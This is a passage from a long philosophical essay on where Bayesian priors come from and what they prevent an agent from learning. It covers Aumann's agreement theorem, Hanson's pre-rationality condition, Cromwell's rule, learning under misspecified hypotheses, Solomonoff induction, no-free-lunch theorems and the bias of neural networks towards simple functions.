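A betting case supports this. Someone makes five copies of a sleeping person, assigns them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and feeds each in proportion to its number for a year. Before they can learn anything about their size, the copies must all make the same bet about which number they have. If they want the most winners, they should bet on 1. If they care about winnings in proportion to body mass, and the heaviest copy weighs more than twice as much as a copy numbered 1, they should bet on 10. Their betting odds therefore reflect whom they care about. Likewise, people can bet that they are not Boltzmann brains if they don't care whether Boltzmann brains win, since these vanish before they can spend anything.

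This is a strong objection to anyone who defends even credences by pointing out that they make the most people win. It also weakens the argument from disagreement, because if several credences are permissible, the two people in the rooms make no mistake by disagreeing. But an agent with no self-locating credences at all would be unable to use some evidence she would like to use. Suppose one theory implies that 99 of 100 duplicates will wake with green hair and one with blue, and a rival theory implies the reverse. An agent who wakes with green hair would like to count this as evidence for the first theory. Both theories imply that somebody wakes with green hair, so her own green hair can favor the first theory only if she has credences about which duplicate she is. *Against Self-Location* accepts that its view may undermine some scientific reasoning of this sort. Another suggestion, which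 Builes attributes to Brian Weatherson, is a maximally imprecise credence, covering the whole range from 0 to 1. Builes objects that on the usual interpretation an agent with this credence would not be more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that she is in R1.

In *Realism about the external world*, Müller tries to remove the question of who and where the agent is. He defends a theory on which a person is fundamentally a pattern of information that is not located in any world, so there is no further fact about where she is. Algorithmic probability then gives the chance that she will be any given pattern next. The theory avoids the choice among observers only by denying that an external world is fundamental, and his co-author McQueen disputes it.

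The best candidate for an observer-neutral prior is therefore one that satisfies the weak form of Center Indifference. Exact duplicates in a finite world can't tell themselves apart from the inside, so an even split avoids favouring one of them for no reason. But the weak form constrains the prior very little. As Dogramaci and colleagues point out, an agent can satisfy it and still give an absurdly high prior probability to being an ordinary person whose experience nobody duplicates. The strong form rules that out, but it also produces the credence of 0.9 in the model with ten worlds, and the agent must still choose between self-sampling and self-indication. No prior seems to be neutral about all of this, so an agent's ur-prior already includes assumptions about what sort of observer she is likely to be.

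## How a prior's origin bears on whether to trust it

An agent must get its prior, the assumptions it starts with, from somewhere. A person's comes from genes and upbringing, and a robot's from a programmer. People often drop an ordinary belief when they learn where it came from. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2006), describes someone who is convinced that fleas sing and then learns that experimenters adjusted her brain to give her odd beliefs. She would probably be irrational to keep believing it. But if the experimenters adjusted her prior, it is less clear what she should do, because she would have to use that prior to judge what the discovery means.

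### The common prior assumption

Most models in economics and game theory give every agent the same prior, which avoids the question. Under this common prior assumption, two agents can have different credences only if they have received different information. Robert Aumann used the assumption in 1976 to prove that two Bayesians cannot disagree if their credences are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both credences, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

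Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, illustrate the theorem with two witnesses, John and Mary, who see the same car speed away. John's first impression is that it was an old tan Ford, while Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. If they have the same prior, each can treat the other's opinion as a summary of what the other saw, and by trading opinions they should reach the same estimate of the car's age. If their priors differ, they can disagree forever, even after sharing everything they saw.

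In *Correlated Equilibrium as an expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), Aumann defended the common prior assumption by contrasting probabilities with tastes. People can't sensibly ask an expert what their own tastes should be, but they do ask experts for probabilities, and they criticise one another for wishful thinking. He held that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) quotes a passage in which Savage, a subjective Bayesian, had explicitly allowed that two reasonable people with the same evidence might differ. In *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (2016), Hédoin finds Aumann's defence purely formal and doubts that the assumption has any clear meaning outside the model. The contrast with tastes suggests that some priors are better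 than others, but it doesn't follow that only one is best.

No two people have ever received exactly the same information, so Aumann used the word broadly, to include a person's experience, upbringing and even genetic makeup. On this reading, siblings who differ from birth have learned different things from their genes. But if genes are information, someone must receive it.

### Empty shells

Aumann described such a recipient in a 1985 working paper but removed the passage before publication. Gilboa's *Why the Empty Shells Were Not Fired* (2010) sets out the argument and explains why Aumann gave it up. The argument starts with adults and traces them back to a time before they had distinct identities.

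1. Adults have different beliefs partly because they have lived different lives. We can treat everything they have learned as a series of updates on the priors they had at birth.
2. Newborns already differ, because they have different genes. So we imagine each person before she had any, as an "empty shell" that can reason about logic and mathematics but does not know which person it will become. The shell later learns its genes and conditionalizes on them.
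3. Before that, there is no reason to distinguish between the shells, since they learn of every difference later. They must therefore all have the same prior.

Gilboa points out that the third step relies on a version of the principle of indifference. The lack of a reason for the shells to differ does not prove that they are alike, and one could just as well ask why different people should be alike in any respect. It is also hard to say what a shell's prior would be. Savage derived a person's credences from her preferences between options, but a shell has no choices to make yet and may have no preferences.

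Aumann found a more serious flaw himself. Suppose that two shells, $a$ and $b$, contain exactly the same list of sentences, including "I am smarter than the other shell." Then $a$ is certain that $a$ is smarter, and $b$ is certain that $b$ is, so the shells have opposite credences about the same event despite being subjectively identical. Even if perfect reasoners would not be vain, the sentence "I am more likely than the other shell to become player 1" causes the same problem, and a shell can believe it without violating logic.

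Replacing "I" with $a$ or $b$ in every sentence does not fix the problem, because each shell would also need to know "I am $a$" or "I am $b$" to tell whose interests to pursue, even after it had become a person. These extra sentences would make the shells different. Gilboa concludes that a rational agent who does not know its own identity from the start can never learn it, so the shells could not start without these sentences and acquire them later. He imagines an angel who whispers "You are Yisrael" into one shell's ear and "You are David" into the other's. The whisper is useful only to a shell that already knows which ear is its own. If both shells instead listen to the same radio broadcast and process it in the same way, they will still be identical when it ends.

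This seems too strong if "identity" includes everything about who one is. The duplicates in rooms R1 and R2 have the same evidence and can have the same credences, but each can find out which room she is in by reading the number on the door. She can do this because she already has the thought "this is what I see", which Gilboa's shells lack. An agent therefore needs some way to refer to itself and its own inputs before it can learn anything else about who it is, so this much self-information must be built in. Aumann's argument fails either way, because shells that cannot think "I" never learn whom they have become, and shells that can may disagree about the facts even when their priors match word for word.

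### Pre-priors

Hanson gives a different argument for common priors, based on what a single agent believes about where her prior came from. It doesn't require agents to have once been identical.

The usual model can't represent such beliefs. It has a set $\Omega$ of states of the world, and each agent $i$ has a prior $p_i$ over those states. Each state is a complete description, so it specifies everything the agents might be unsure about. As Aumann explains, everyone therefore knows everyone's prior. If one agent could be unsure whether another's prior was $P$ or $P'$, the descriptions would be incomplete, and the modeller would have to split states until each one specified the prior. So no agent in the model can assign a probability to having been given a different prior.

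Hanson embeds this model in a larger one.

1. A *pre-state* is a pair $(\omega, p)$. The first part, $\omega$, is an ordinary state of the world. The second part, $p = (p_1, \ldots, p_N)$, specifies which prior each of the $N$ agents receives.
2. Each agent has an imaginary counterpart, a *pre-agent*, who does not yet know which priors the agents will receive. The pre-agent's credences over pre-states are the *pre-prior*, $q_i$. Different agents may have different pre-priors.
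3. The pre-agent then learns who has received which prior, and from that point on has the same credences as the ordinary agent.

The third step gives Hanson's *pre-rationality condition*. For every event $E$ and every assignment of priors $p$,

$$q_i(E \mid p) = p_i(E).$$

If the pre-agent supposes that it has been given a certain prior, its credence in rain must equal the probability of rain under that prior. Like a hyperprior over reference machines, a pre-prior includes a distribution over priors, but it also covers how the assignment of priors relates to the rest of the world.

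Hanson does not claim that anyone was ever a pre-agent. The pre-prior represents what an agent considers reasonable to believe about how people came by their priors. Most of what people believe about this, such as the rules of genetic inheritance, they learned long after birth. Hanson therefore extends the condition to allow for background information $B$:

$$q_i(E \mid p, B) = p_i(E \mid B).$$

### Two siblings and a lottery

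Suppose a gene for optimism makes its bearer start with a credence of 0.8 that next winter will be mild, and a gene for pessimism makes its bearer start with 0.4. A fair lottery assigns one gene to each of two siblings, Ann and Ben. Ann gets the gene for optimism and Ben the gene for pessimism. Both know how the lottery worked and accept that it had nothing to do with the weather.

Let $E$ be the event that next winter is mild, and let $q$ be Ann's pre-prior.

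1. The condition must hold for the assignment that actually occurred, so $q(E \mid \text{Ann } 0.8, \text{Ben } 0.4) = 0.8$.
2. It must also hold for the assignment that could have occurred instead, so $q(E \mid \text{Ann } 0.4, \text{Ben } 0.8) = 0.4$.
3. Ann believes that the lottery was unrelated to the weather, so a mild winter is equally probable under both assignments. The two left-hand sides are therefore equal.

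It would follow that 0.8 = 0.4, so Ann violates the condition. Ben does too, by the same reasoning with the numbers swapped. If only one of them accepted that the lottery was unrelated to the weather, that sibling would still violate it.

Each of them could satisfy the condition by believing something else about the lottery. The table shows what each would have to believe if each also thinks the two assignments were equally probable.

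| | Ann's pre-prior | Ben's pre-prior |
|---|---|---|
| Mild winter, if Ann gets 0.8 and Ben 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Mild winter, if Ann gets 0.4 and Ben 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Ann gets 0.8, given that the winter will be mild | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Ann would have to believe that she is more likely to inherit the optimistic gene if the coming winter will be mild, and Ben would have to believe the same about himself. They would then disagree about the lottery as well as the weather, and their disagreement about the lottery is the "origin dispute" in Hanson's title.

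The theorem generalises this reasoning. Suppose that agent $i$ considers an event equally probable whichever way round she and agent $j$ receive two priors, $P$ and $P'$:

$$q_i(E \mid p_i = P,\ p_j = P') = q_i(E \mid p_i = P',\ p_j = P).$$

By the pre-rationality condition, the left side equals $P(E)$ and the right side equals $P'(E)$, so the two priors agree about $E$. Agents must therefore have the same prior if they satisfy the condition and think their priors could have been swapped without affecting the events in question. The theorem does not determine which prior that is. Ann and Ben would meet the condition whether genes gave everyone 0.8 or everyone 0.1.

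A related result concerns other people's priors. If the siblings' genes came from separate draws, both could be optimists. Ann's pre-prior would have to make a mild winter 80% probable whenever she has the optimistic gene, whichever gene Ben has. She must believe that her own prior tracks the truth and that Ben's adds no information once she has taken hers into account. Hanson observes that ordinary science gives little support to such beliefs. The rules of inheritance apply equally to siblings, and theories of how children copy the adults around them give little reason to think that some children are better at choosing accurate beliefs to copy. If one child does learn more from the same adults, Hanson counts this as a difference in information, which the model represents separately from priors.

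### Priors that favour their owners

Few real disagreements are about something a gene could settle directly. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson follows Cowen and Hanson in tracing the causes of differing priors back to conception, and wonders whether DNA could encode those priors. Cowen and Hanson think it could not encode many, because people can have independent, detailed opinions on far more topics than there are bits in human DNA.

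But DNA might well encode the belief that one reasons better than other people, and that belief could produce all the others. Moods and the way people first hear about a topic push their opinions in random directions. People who also start out convinced that they reason better than others will tend to keep these opinions when others disagree. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague.

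John and Mary could both have this prior. John thinks that he reasons better than Mary, and that if he had been Mary, he would have thought that Mary reasons better than John. In one sense they share a prior, just as the two shells share the sentence "I am smarter than the other shell". But they disagree about who reasons better, so they lack the common prior that Aumann's theorem requires.

Cowen and Hanson discuss a requirement, indexical independence, that would exclude such priors. How likely John is to be right may depend on his experience, education and intelligence. Once an agent has taken enough of these facts into account, whether she *is* John or Mary shouldn't change her prediction. This is reasonable for beliefs about who argues better, because the quality of John's arguments doesn't depend on who happens to be John. It is less clear that the requirement applies to every belief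 about oneself. An agent who followed it strictly could not be more confident that she is undeceived merely because she is the one asking, but some replies to scepticism rely on that extra confidence.

### What the condition asks for

The siblings are a persuasive case for Hanson because the lottery treated them alike. But the condition covers every prior the agent thinks she might have received, including those from processes she has good reason to distrust.

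*Hansonian Pre-Rationality* describes an artificial agent whose drunk programmer set its level of optimism by mashing the number pad. Suppose a drunk programmer would give the agent a credence of 0.9 that a fair coin will land heads, and a sober one would give it 0.5. An agent set to 0.5 would think that a setting of 0.9 would have been a mistake, and that heads would still have had a probability of 0.5. But the pre-rationality condition requires the agent's pre-prior to give heads a probability of 0.9 if the programmer was drunk. The agent therefore violates the condition by recognising that it could have had a bad prior, even though the prior it has is good.

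Dai took this as a reason for doubt. In *Reflections on Prerationality*, he pointed out that a rational creator would have given people priors that satisfy the condition, but that people owe their priors to evolution, which is not a rational process. Hanson replied that he did not think the condition depended much on whether an agent had a rational creator, and that the point was for the agent to take account of the information in how she was created. Dai seems right about the mathematics, because an agent who satisfies the condition treats each prior she might have received as a reliable signal of how probable things are, and only some processes produce reliable signals.

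Demski suggests a more modest reading in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*. On this reading, an agent who learns that chance affected part of her prior should correct for that part, and the condition describes her credences after all such corrections. Ann would move from 0.8 towards what is typical of her species once she understood the genetics. Hanson allows that a prior based on the species' average attitudes may satisfy the condition. Demski's reading makes the requirement more plausible, but the condition does not specify how to make the corrections.

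### An agent that fails the condition

Dai's main complaint is that the condition does not help an agent that fails it. He imagines a programmer who tosses a coin to decide whether a robot starts with a credence of 0.6 or 0.4 that a second coin will land heads. Suppose the robot is given 0.6 and learns how this number was chosen. Its prior assigns heads a probability of 0.6 however the programmer's coin landed, so when it conditions on having been given 0.6, it gets 0.6 again and finds nothing to correct. It fails the condition only in the case where it was given 0.4, which did not happen.

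The robot would satisfy the condition if both possible versions of it adopted the same credence, whether that was 0.5 or 0.9. Dai tentatively proposed a way to choose between such values. The two versions cannot communicate, but they are mirror images, with credences of 0.4 and 0.6 that are equally far from 0.5. Each can therefore infer that if it moved to 0.5, the other would do the same. It can't infer this about any other value. The proposal doesn't work for Ann's 0.8 and Ben's 0.4, which are not symmetric around 0.5, and evolution is unlikely to provide such symmetry.

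Hanson replied that nobody should expect a complete procedure for becoming rational from any starting point, and that he was only adding one more constraint to those theorists are slowly collecting. Demski answered that Dai had asked about one starting point, a robot that breaks no law of probability or expected utility, so it was fair to ask what could motivate the robot to change or how it should do so. But Demski did not think a newly proposed constraint had to answer those questions. He compared Hanson's paper with John Nash's first account of equilibrium in games, which left open how players might reach one.

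Demski also points out that an agent who already knows her prior gives probability zero to having any other, so $q(E \mid p)$ is undefined for every other prior. The second step of the argument about Ann uses one of these undefined values, her credence in a mild winter given that she has the prior 0.4. Hanson introduced pre-agents to supply these values. But no real agent has a pre-prior, and Demski asks why a rule about pre-priors should persuade an agent who reasons without one.

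This objection applies to the formal argument more than to the idea behind it. Ann can answer the question "if I had inherited the other gene, would the winter have been any milder?" without having been a pre-agent. Her answer is a counterfactual judgment. Demski agrees that pre-priors might represent such judgments, but warns that counterfactual reasoning has difficulties of its own. If the condition applied only to her actual prior, Ann could satisfy it without changing her mind, by believing that a mild winter has a probability of 0.8 whichever gene she inherited. So the case for common priors depends on whether she must also endorse the prior she would have had with the other gene.

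### Beliefs and values

Genes influence what people want as well as what they believe, and Dai argued that Hanson's reasoning would apply to both. If a pre-agent learns its values the same way it learns its prior, agents who might have had each other's values should apparently all want the same things. Dai considered this absurd unless something distinguishes values from priors.

Hanson answered that beliefs are about the world, while values are about the agent. A different gene would not have changed the coming winter, so Ann has a reason not to want her credence about it to depend on which gene she inherited. But if the gene had given her different tastes, the facts about what she likes would have been different, so it would be reasonable for her values to differ too.

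This distinction is sensible, but we can't tell from an agent's choices where to draw the line. An agent who maximises expected utility multiplies each outcome's probability by its value and adds up the results. Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.8 in a mild winter. Someone with a credence of 0.4 who cared twice as much as Ann about what happens in a mild winter, and a third as much about what happens in a harsh one, would make the same choices. Hanson acknowledges this equivalence in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, but replies that people mean different things by calling an event unlikely and by calling its outcome unimportant.

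### Whether averaging would help

If Ann and Ben accept that chance alone explains their difference, they may be tempted to average their priors. Demski finds something like this reasonable when a difference in belief is due only to genetic chance, though Hanson does not tell agents to do it in his paper.

Ann and Ben could average their probabilities in more than one way. The ordinary average of 0.8 and 0.4 is 0.6. If they took this average and then updated on evidence three times as probable given a mild winter as given a harsh one, they would get about 0.82. If they updated separately and then averaged, they would get about 0.79. Averaging the logarithms of their odds gives about 0.62 before the evidence and 0.83 after it, whether they average or update first.

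One participant in the discussion of Demski's essay doubted that averaging arbitrary priors would make anyone more accurate. Suppose that at birth everyone rolls a die for each of many propositions and takes a tenth of the result as their prior. The average prior is then about 0.35 for every proposition. It contains no more information about the propositions than the individual priors do, because it comes from the same dice.

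Another participant replied that averaging removes the random variation even if it adds no knowledge. This is correct if we measure error as the squared difference between a credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false).

| Credence used | Average squared error if the proposition is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The individual's own roll | 0.452 | 0.152 |
| The species average, 0.35 | 0.423 | 0.123 |
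| An even split, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Replacing individual rolls with 0.35 reduces the average error by about 0.03 in both cases. But this is an average over everyone, and someone who rolled a 6 for a true proposition becomes less accurate by switching. Averaging also leaves any shared bias in place. If half of the propositions are true, 0.5 does better than 0.35, and the agents couldn't learn this from the dice.

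Whether averaging helps also depends on how we measure error. Suppose we count only how often a credence is on the correct side of 0.5. If most of the propositions are true, the species average then does worse than the individual rolls, because it is on the wrong side for every true proposition, while people who roll a 6 are on the right side. Averaging is therefore a sound way to remove noise under some measures of error, but it makes a prior trustworthy only if the process that produced everyone's priors was trustworthy.

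### Judging a prior from inside

Evolution might have been such a process. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asks whether he should trust his brain, given where it came from. He sees specific reasons for doubt, since natural selection shaped the human brain for life on the savanna and not for mathematics. He is also somewhat reassured, because selection would quickly have eliminated brains that expected the opposite of what they had experienced. This gives people some reason to trust their basic expectations about things that affected their ancestors' survival, but much less reason to trust an inherited opinion about the size of the universe.

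The reasoning is circular, because Yudkowsky believes in natural selection on the basis of evidence, which he weighs with the brain whose reliability is in question. He accepts this because he sees no alternative. Even if he handed the question to a computer program, he would be relying on his own decision to trust the program. He also doubts that any argument could persuade a mind that started with nothing, since it may be impossible to persuade even a listener who only lacks the ability to draw simple logical inferences.

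He distinguishes between exempting an assumption from scrutiny and scrutinising it with a mind that relies on it, so he doesn't conclude that an agent may assume whatever she likes. Suppose a sheet of paper has two sentences on it, "Everything on this sheet of paper is true" and "The mass of a helium atom is 20 grams." Someone who believed the sheet could still ask how those words might have come to match the mass of a helium atom, and would find no good answer. People who ask the same question about their brains can at least describe a process that would tend to make some of their beliefs accurate.

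Demski describes Yudkowsky as holding that people should not give up a prior just because they discover a bias in the process that produced it, since every chain of justification includes some biased step. On this view, Ann can resist Hanson and keep her 0.8 if it still seems right when she examines it with everything else she believes.

Hanson's argument doesn't require Ann to step outside her own mind, however. He describes it as depending only on consistency among a single agent's beliefs. Ann herself believes in Mendel's rules and believes that the lottery had nothing to do with the weather. In his later example, someone has just used a probe to change a person's prior at random. Hanson expects that the person would want to reverse the change, and she would decide this with her altered mind. Yudkowsky seems to recommend the same thing when he advises questioning one's brain with the full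 force of one's current mind.

The person with the probe is better off than Ann in one respect, because she had another prior a few minutes earlier and can go back to it. In a similar example from Demski, cosmic rays sometimes hit a robot's memory. The robot's designers can program it to repair itself when it finds evidence that a ray has altered its beliefs, provided the damage is not too severe. Ann has no earlier prior to restore. She can learn that a lottery chose her 0.8 and conclude that she has no special reason to prefer it to Ben's 0.4, but she needs further opinions about winters, or about how well people judge them, before she can replace it with another number.

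Self-examination can also leave a bad prior unchanged. Yudkowsky imagines beings with an anti-inductive prior, whose predictions keep failing. When asked why they still use it, they answer that it has never worked before, which by their own standards is a good reason to expect it to work next time.

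## What an agent cannot learn because its prior leaves it out

Beings with an anti-inductive prior can examine it and find no reason to change it. More evidence may not help an agent either, because it can only move probability among possibilities to which her prior already gives some weight.

### Probability zero

No likelihood is greater than 1, so Bayes's rule implies that

$$P(H \mid E) \le \frac{P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

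If $P(H)$ is zero, the posterior is zero too, however well $H$ predicted the evidence. The next update starts from that posterior, so the credence stays at zero. A credence of 1 is just as permanent, since it leaves zero for everything else. If the agent observes something she had given probability zero, $P(E)$ is zero and the update is undefined, because it would require dividing by zero. Sterkenburg, borrowing Kevin Kelly's description, says a predictor in this position would "go into a coma".

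The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised people to assign probabilities of 0 and 1 only to statements that logic alone shows to be false or true. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. Lindley would leave perhaps one chance in a million that the moon is made of green cheese, so that astronauts who came back with samples could change his mind. About 20 bits of evidence would raise that probability to about one half, but no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero.

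An agent cannot follow the rule of giving every hypothesis a positive probability if there are uncountably many incompatible hypotheses, meaning too many for even an infinite numbered list. At most two of them can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on. Every hypothesis with positive probability appears in one of these finite groups, so an agent could number all the hypotheses that have positive probability. The possible biases of a coin are uncountable because they include every real number from 0 to 1, so any prior over them must give almost all exact values a probability of zero.

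Giving zero probability to a single value does less harm when every range around that value has positive probability. An agent with a uniform prior over a coin's bias gives zero probability to a bias of exactly 0.8, but after 8,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, she is about 99% sure that the bias lies between 0.79 and 0.81. She can never come to believe that it is exactly 0.8, or that the coin is exactly fair, unless she reserves some probability for those values in advance. She can do this for a list of values, even an infinite one, but not for every value between 0 and 1.

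Philosophers call the general requirement to avoid zero probabilities "regularity". De Canson (2020), in *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, adopts a weaker requirement, humility, which forbids credences of 0 and 1 only in claims about what the agent has not observed. Even humility cannot be met for every exact bias if probabilities are ordinary real numbers. A workable version would forbid zeros only for hypotheses that the agent might one day have reason to single out, but she may not know in advance which those are.

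### When every hypothesis is false

Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, but an agent's prior allows only a 20% or a 50% chance of heads, and she gives each a probability of 1/2. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 50% by $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$, and each tail multiplies them by $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$. After eight heads in ten tosses, the odds are about 600 to 1 in favour of a fair coin. After 32 heads in 40 tosses, they are over a hundred billion to 1.

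Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far each hypothesis is from the truth. If the true chance of heads is $p$ and a hypothesis gives $q$, it is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \log_2 \frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

This is the average number of extra bits per toss that someone who relies on $q$ loses, compared with someone who knows $p$. For the agent's two hypotheses,

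$$D(0.8 \,\|\, 0.5) \approx 0.28, \qquad D(0.8 \,\|\, 0.2) = 1.2.$$

The fair-coin hypothesis gains about 0.92 bits per toss on its rival, so the agent becomes certain that the coin is fair. She then loses an extra 0.28 bits per toss for as long as the tossing continues. Her calculations don't reveal the mistake. A fair coin gives 80 or more heads in 100 tosses less than once in a billion trials, and a statistician who noticed this would reject both hypotheses. But conditionalization only compares the hypotheses on the list with one another, and that result would be even less likely from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time.

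Robert Berk proved a general theorem about such cases in 1966. He assumed that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that some technical conditions hold, chiefly that the hypotheses' predictions vary smoothly. With probability 1, the agent's posterior then concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy from the true distribution, among those her prior does not exclude. If her prior includes the true distribution, the posterior converges to it, because its relative entropy is zero. Otherwise, the posterior concentrates on the false hypotheses that are closest to the truth by this measure.

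If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, an agent whose prior leaves out the truth may never settle on either. Suppose a coin is fair, but her prior allows only a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four, so the odds depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails. That lead wanders up and down without limit, so she becomes almost certain of one false hypothesis, then of the other, and keeps switching forever.

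The hypothesis with the smallest relative entropy is also not always the most useful one. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time and the agent considers only "always heads" and "fair", the first tail rules out "always heads". She then becomes certain that the coin is fair, even though "always heads" predicts 99% of flips correctly.

An agent's errors about one subject can keep it from learning about another. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy explained in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that an agent whose hypotheses all fail on the odd-numbered bits of a sequence may also fail to learn about the even-numbered bits, even if one of its hypotheses describes those correctly.

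| Hypothesis | Chance of 1 on even bits | Chance of 1 on odd bits | Relative entropy per pair of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 1.20 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0.56 |

She becomes certain of B, although A was exactly right about the even bits. If her list had included every combination of the even and odd chances, she would have become certain of the combination of 80% and 50%, which has a relative entropy of 0.28. Her prior links the two halves, so an error about one leads to an error about the other. Most real theories link many subjects, and an agent that is smaller than its world can rarely expect to have the complete truth on its list.

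### Uncomputable worlds

A universal prior leaves out much less. It gives positive probability to every finite string of bits and some weight to every computable process, but zero probability to any infinite sequence that no program can print.

In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) illustrates this with a story. Aliens offer to sell humanity black boxes that solve the halting problem. The boxes can tell whether any program will eventually stop, which no ordinary computer can do for every program. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of, and it passes. Many people are ready to buy, but the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from fraud uses a universal prior. It therefore gives zero probability to the existence of such boxes and attributes the sample's record to chance. Dai thinks people would not be so stubborn.

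A prior based on more powerful machines still leaves out machines more powerful than those. If the hypotheses are programs for a computer that has one of the aliens' boxes, they exclude a box that solves the halting problem for those programs. Dai had once hoped to avoid this by measuring complexity in the language of set theory, but that measure gives zero probability to a device that can decide every statement of set theory.

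Dai's later list of puzzles, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, adds an argument that applies to any prior $P$. Let $\varepsilon$ be a tiny number with a short name. Then "the first object on some standard list to which $P$ gives a probability below $\varepsilon$" is a short description of that object. If objects with short descriptions deserve a reasonable probability, $P$ has given this one too little. One objection in the discussion was that the description is not a program, so Solomonoff's theory doesn't imply that the object should get a higher probability. Dai answered that nobody can be sure that physics doesn't allow a device that would find the object. The argument therefore counts more against trying to cover every describable possibility with one formal prior than against Solomonoff's narrower aim.

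Yudkowsky defended that narrower aim in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, a discussion that Dai (2009) began. In his view, the universal prior is meant to do as well as any computable way of reasoning about the universe, and it does not assume that the universe itself is computable. The regret bound supports this view because it also covers uncomputable sequences. If humans are computable predictors, even a human who believes in the aliens' box can outperform the universal predictor by at most a fixed number of bits.

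The universal predictor would predict the box's answers very well. Suppose the scientists ask the box about the first 1,048,576 programs on a standard list. Given the number of those programs that stop, a short program could reproduce all the answers by running the programs side by side until that many had stopped, then reporting that the rest never will. That number takes about 20 bits to write down, so the predictor's total loss over more than a million answers is at most about 20 bits, plus an overhead that depends mainly on the reference machine. The AI in the story should therefore not put the box's record down to chance. It gives zero probability to the claim that the box will be right forever, but it should expect most of the next few thousand answers to be right, and those may be all that matter to someone deciding whether to buy a box.

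This reply covers predictions scored by log loss, but Dai found bets for which it fails. One is a game that uses "busy beaver" numbers, which are roughly the largest numbers that programs of a given size can print before stopping. They grow too fast for any program to calculate them all. The game's sequence consists of runs of 1s whose lengths are busy beaver numbers, with a single 0 after each run. In each round, a player can bet on 1 and receive $2^{-100}$ whatever comes next, or bet on 0 and receive 1 if a 0 comes and nothing otherwise.

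A person who knows how the sequence works will soon bet on 1 every time, because betting on 0 until the next 0 comes would give up far more than it would win. The universal predictor bets on 0 whenever it gives a 0 a probability above $2^{-100}$. It does so at every point with a short enough description, such as when the present run is exactly twice as long as the last one. In the later runs these bets always lose, and they never stop, so the predictor falls behind that person without limit, even though it gives up only $2^{-100}$ each time.

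Yudkowsky asked for natural examples, but this one still depends on a peculiar sequence and peculiar stakes. It does show that a good log loss doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* raises a different worry, that an agent with a universal prior could never realise, as Dai believes people have, that its prior was wrong. The worry seems justified for an agent that only conditionalizes. Such an agent could predict the papers that criticise its prior without ever having a reason to act on them.

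### No free lunch

Even well-chosen priors restrict what an agent can learn, because every learning method fails somewhere. No-free-lunch theorems are precise versions of this claim. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, cite one from a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. It concerns algorithms that learn from $m$ labelled examples to label new inputs as 0 or 1, where $m$ is less than half the number of possible inputs. For any such algorithm, there is a situation in which some rule labels every input correctly, yet the algorithm has at least a 1/7 chance of having an error rate of 1/8 or more.

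1. Choose $2m$ inputs, make them all equally likely, and consider all $2^{2m}$ ways of labelling them.
2. The algorithm sees at most $m$ of the inputs. For any input it has not seen, half of the labellings that fit the examples give 0 and half give 1. Averaged over the labellings, its guess there is wrong half the time.
3. At least half of the inputs are unseen, so its average error rate over all labellings is at least 1/4. Some particular labelling must therefore give it an average error rate of at least 1/4.
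4. An error rate cannot exceed 1. If it averages at least 1/4 over random samples of examples, it must be 1/8 or more with a probability of at least 1/7.

Another version of the theorem stops at the second step and concludes that every algorithm gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, averaged over all labellings with equal weights. Those equal weights are the sequence-uniform prior again, which rules out learning from experience, so this version has little force for anyone who doesn't share that prior. The textbook version doesn't assume that prior, but it shows only that each algorithm would do badly in some situation, not that anyone will meet that situation.

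Some guarantees still hold. If a class of rules is not too flexible, an algorithm that picks the rule with the fewest errors on enough examples will probably do almost as well as the best rule in the class. The examples can come from any distribution, provided that they are independent and new cases come from the same one. If every rule in the class is bad, the chosen rule will be bad too, but Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the learner will probably notice, because the rule's error rate on the examples will be about as high as on new cases. The agent who was certain of a fair coin had no such warning, because she never compared her hypotheses with anything outside her list.

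### The inductive bias of neural networks

Modern neural networks seem to have almost no restrictions on the rules they can represent. They can fit a set of images perfectly even with random labels, yet they also do well on new images when trained on genuine labels. The guarantee for inflexible classes of rules can't explain this success, because the networks' class is so flexible. Their success must depend partly on which of the rules that fit the data training tends to select.

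Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis described neural networks' bias towards simple functions in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), and Mingard's group later measured it. This left open whether simplicity or some other property of the networks accounted for their success. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023; published in a journal in 2025) by varying the strength of the bias.

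Their networks learned functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore $2^{128}$ functions, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. They took a network's prior for a function to be the probability that the network computes it when its parameters are random, and they used the compression-based measure mentioned earlier for the function's complexity. In one type of network, drawing the initial parameters from a wider range weakened the preference for simple functions. They trained networks on 64 of the inputs until the networks made no errors on those inputs, then tested them on the other 64.

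- Networks with the strong bias did well when the target function was simple.
- Networks with the weak bias did significantly worse on the same simple targets.
- A learner with no bias, which picked at random among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the examples, did no better than chance.
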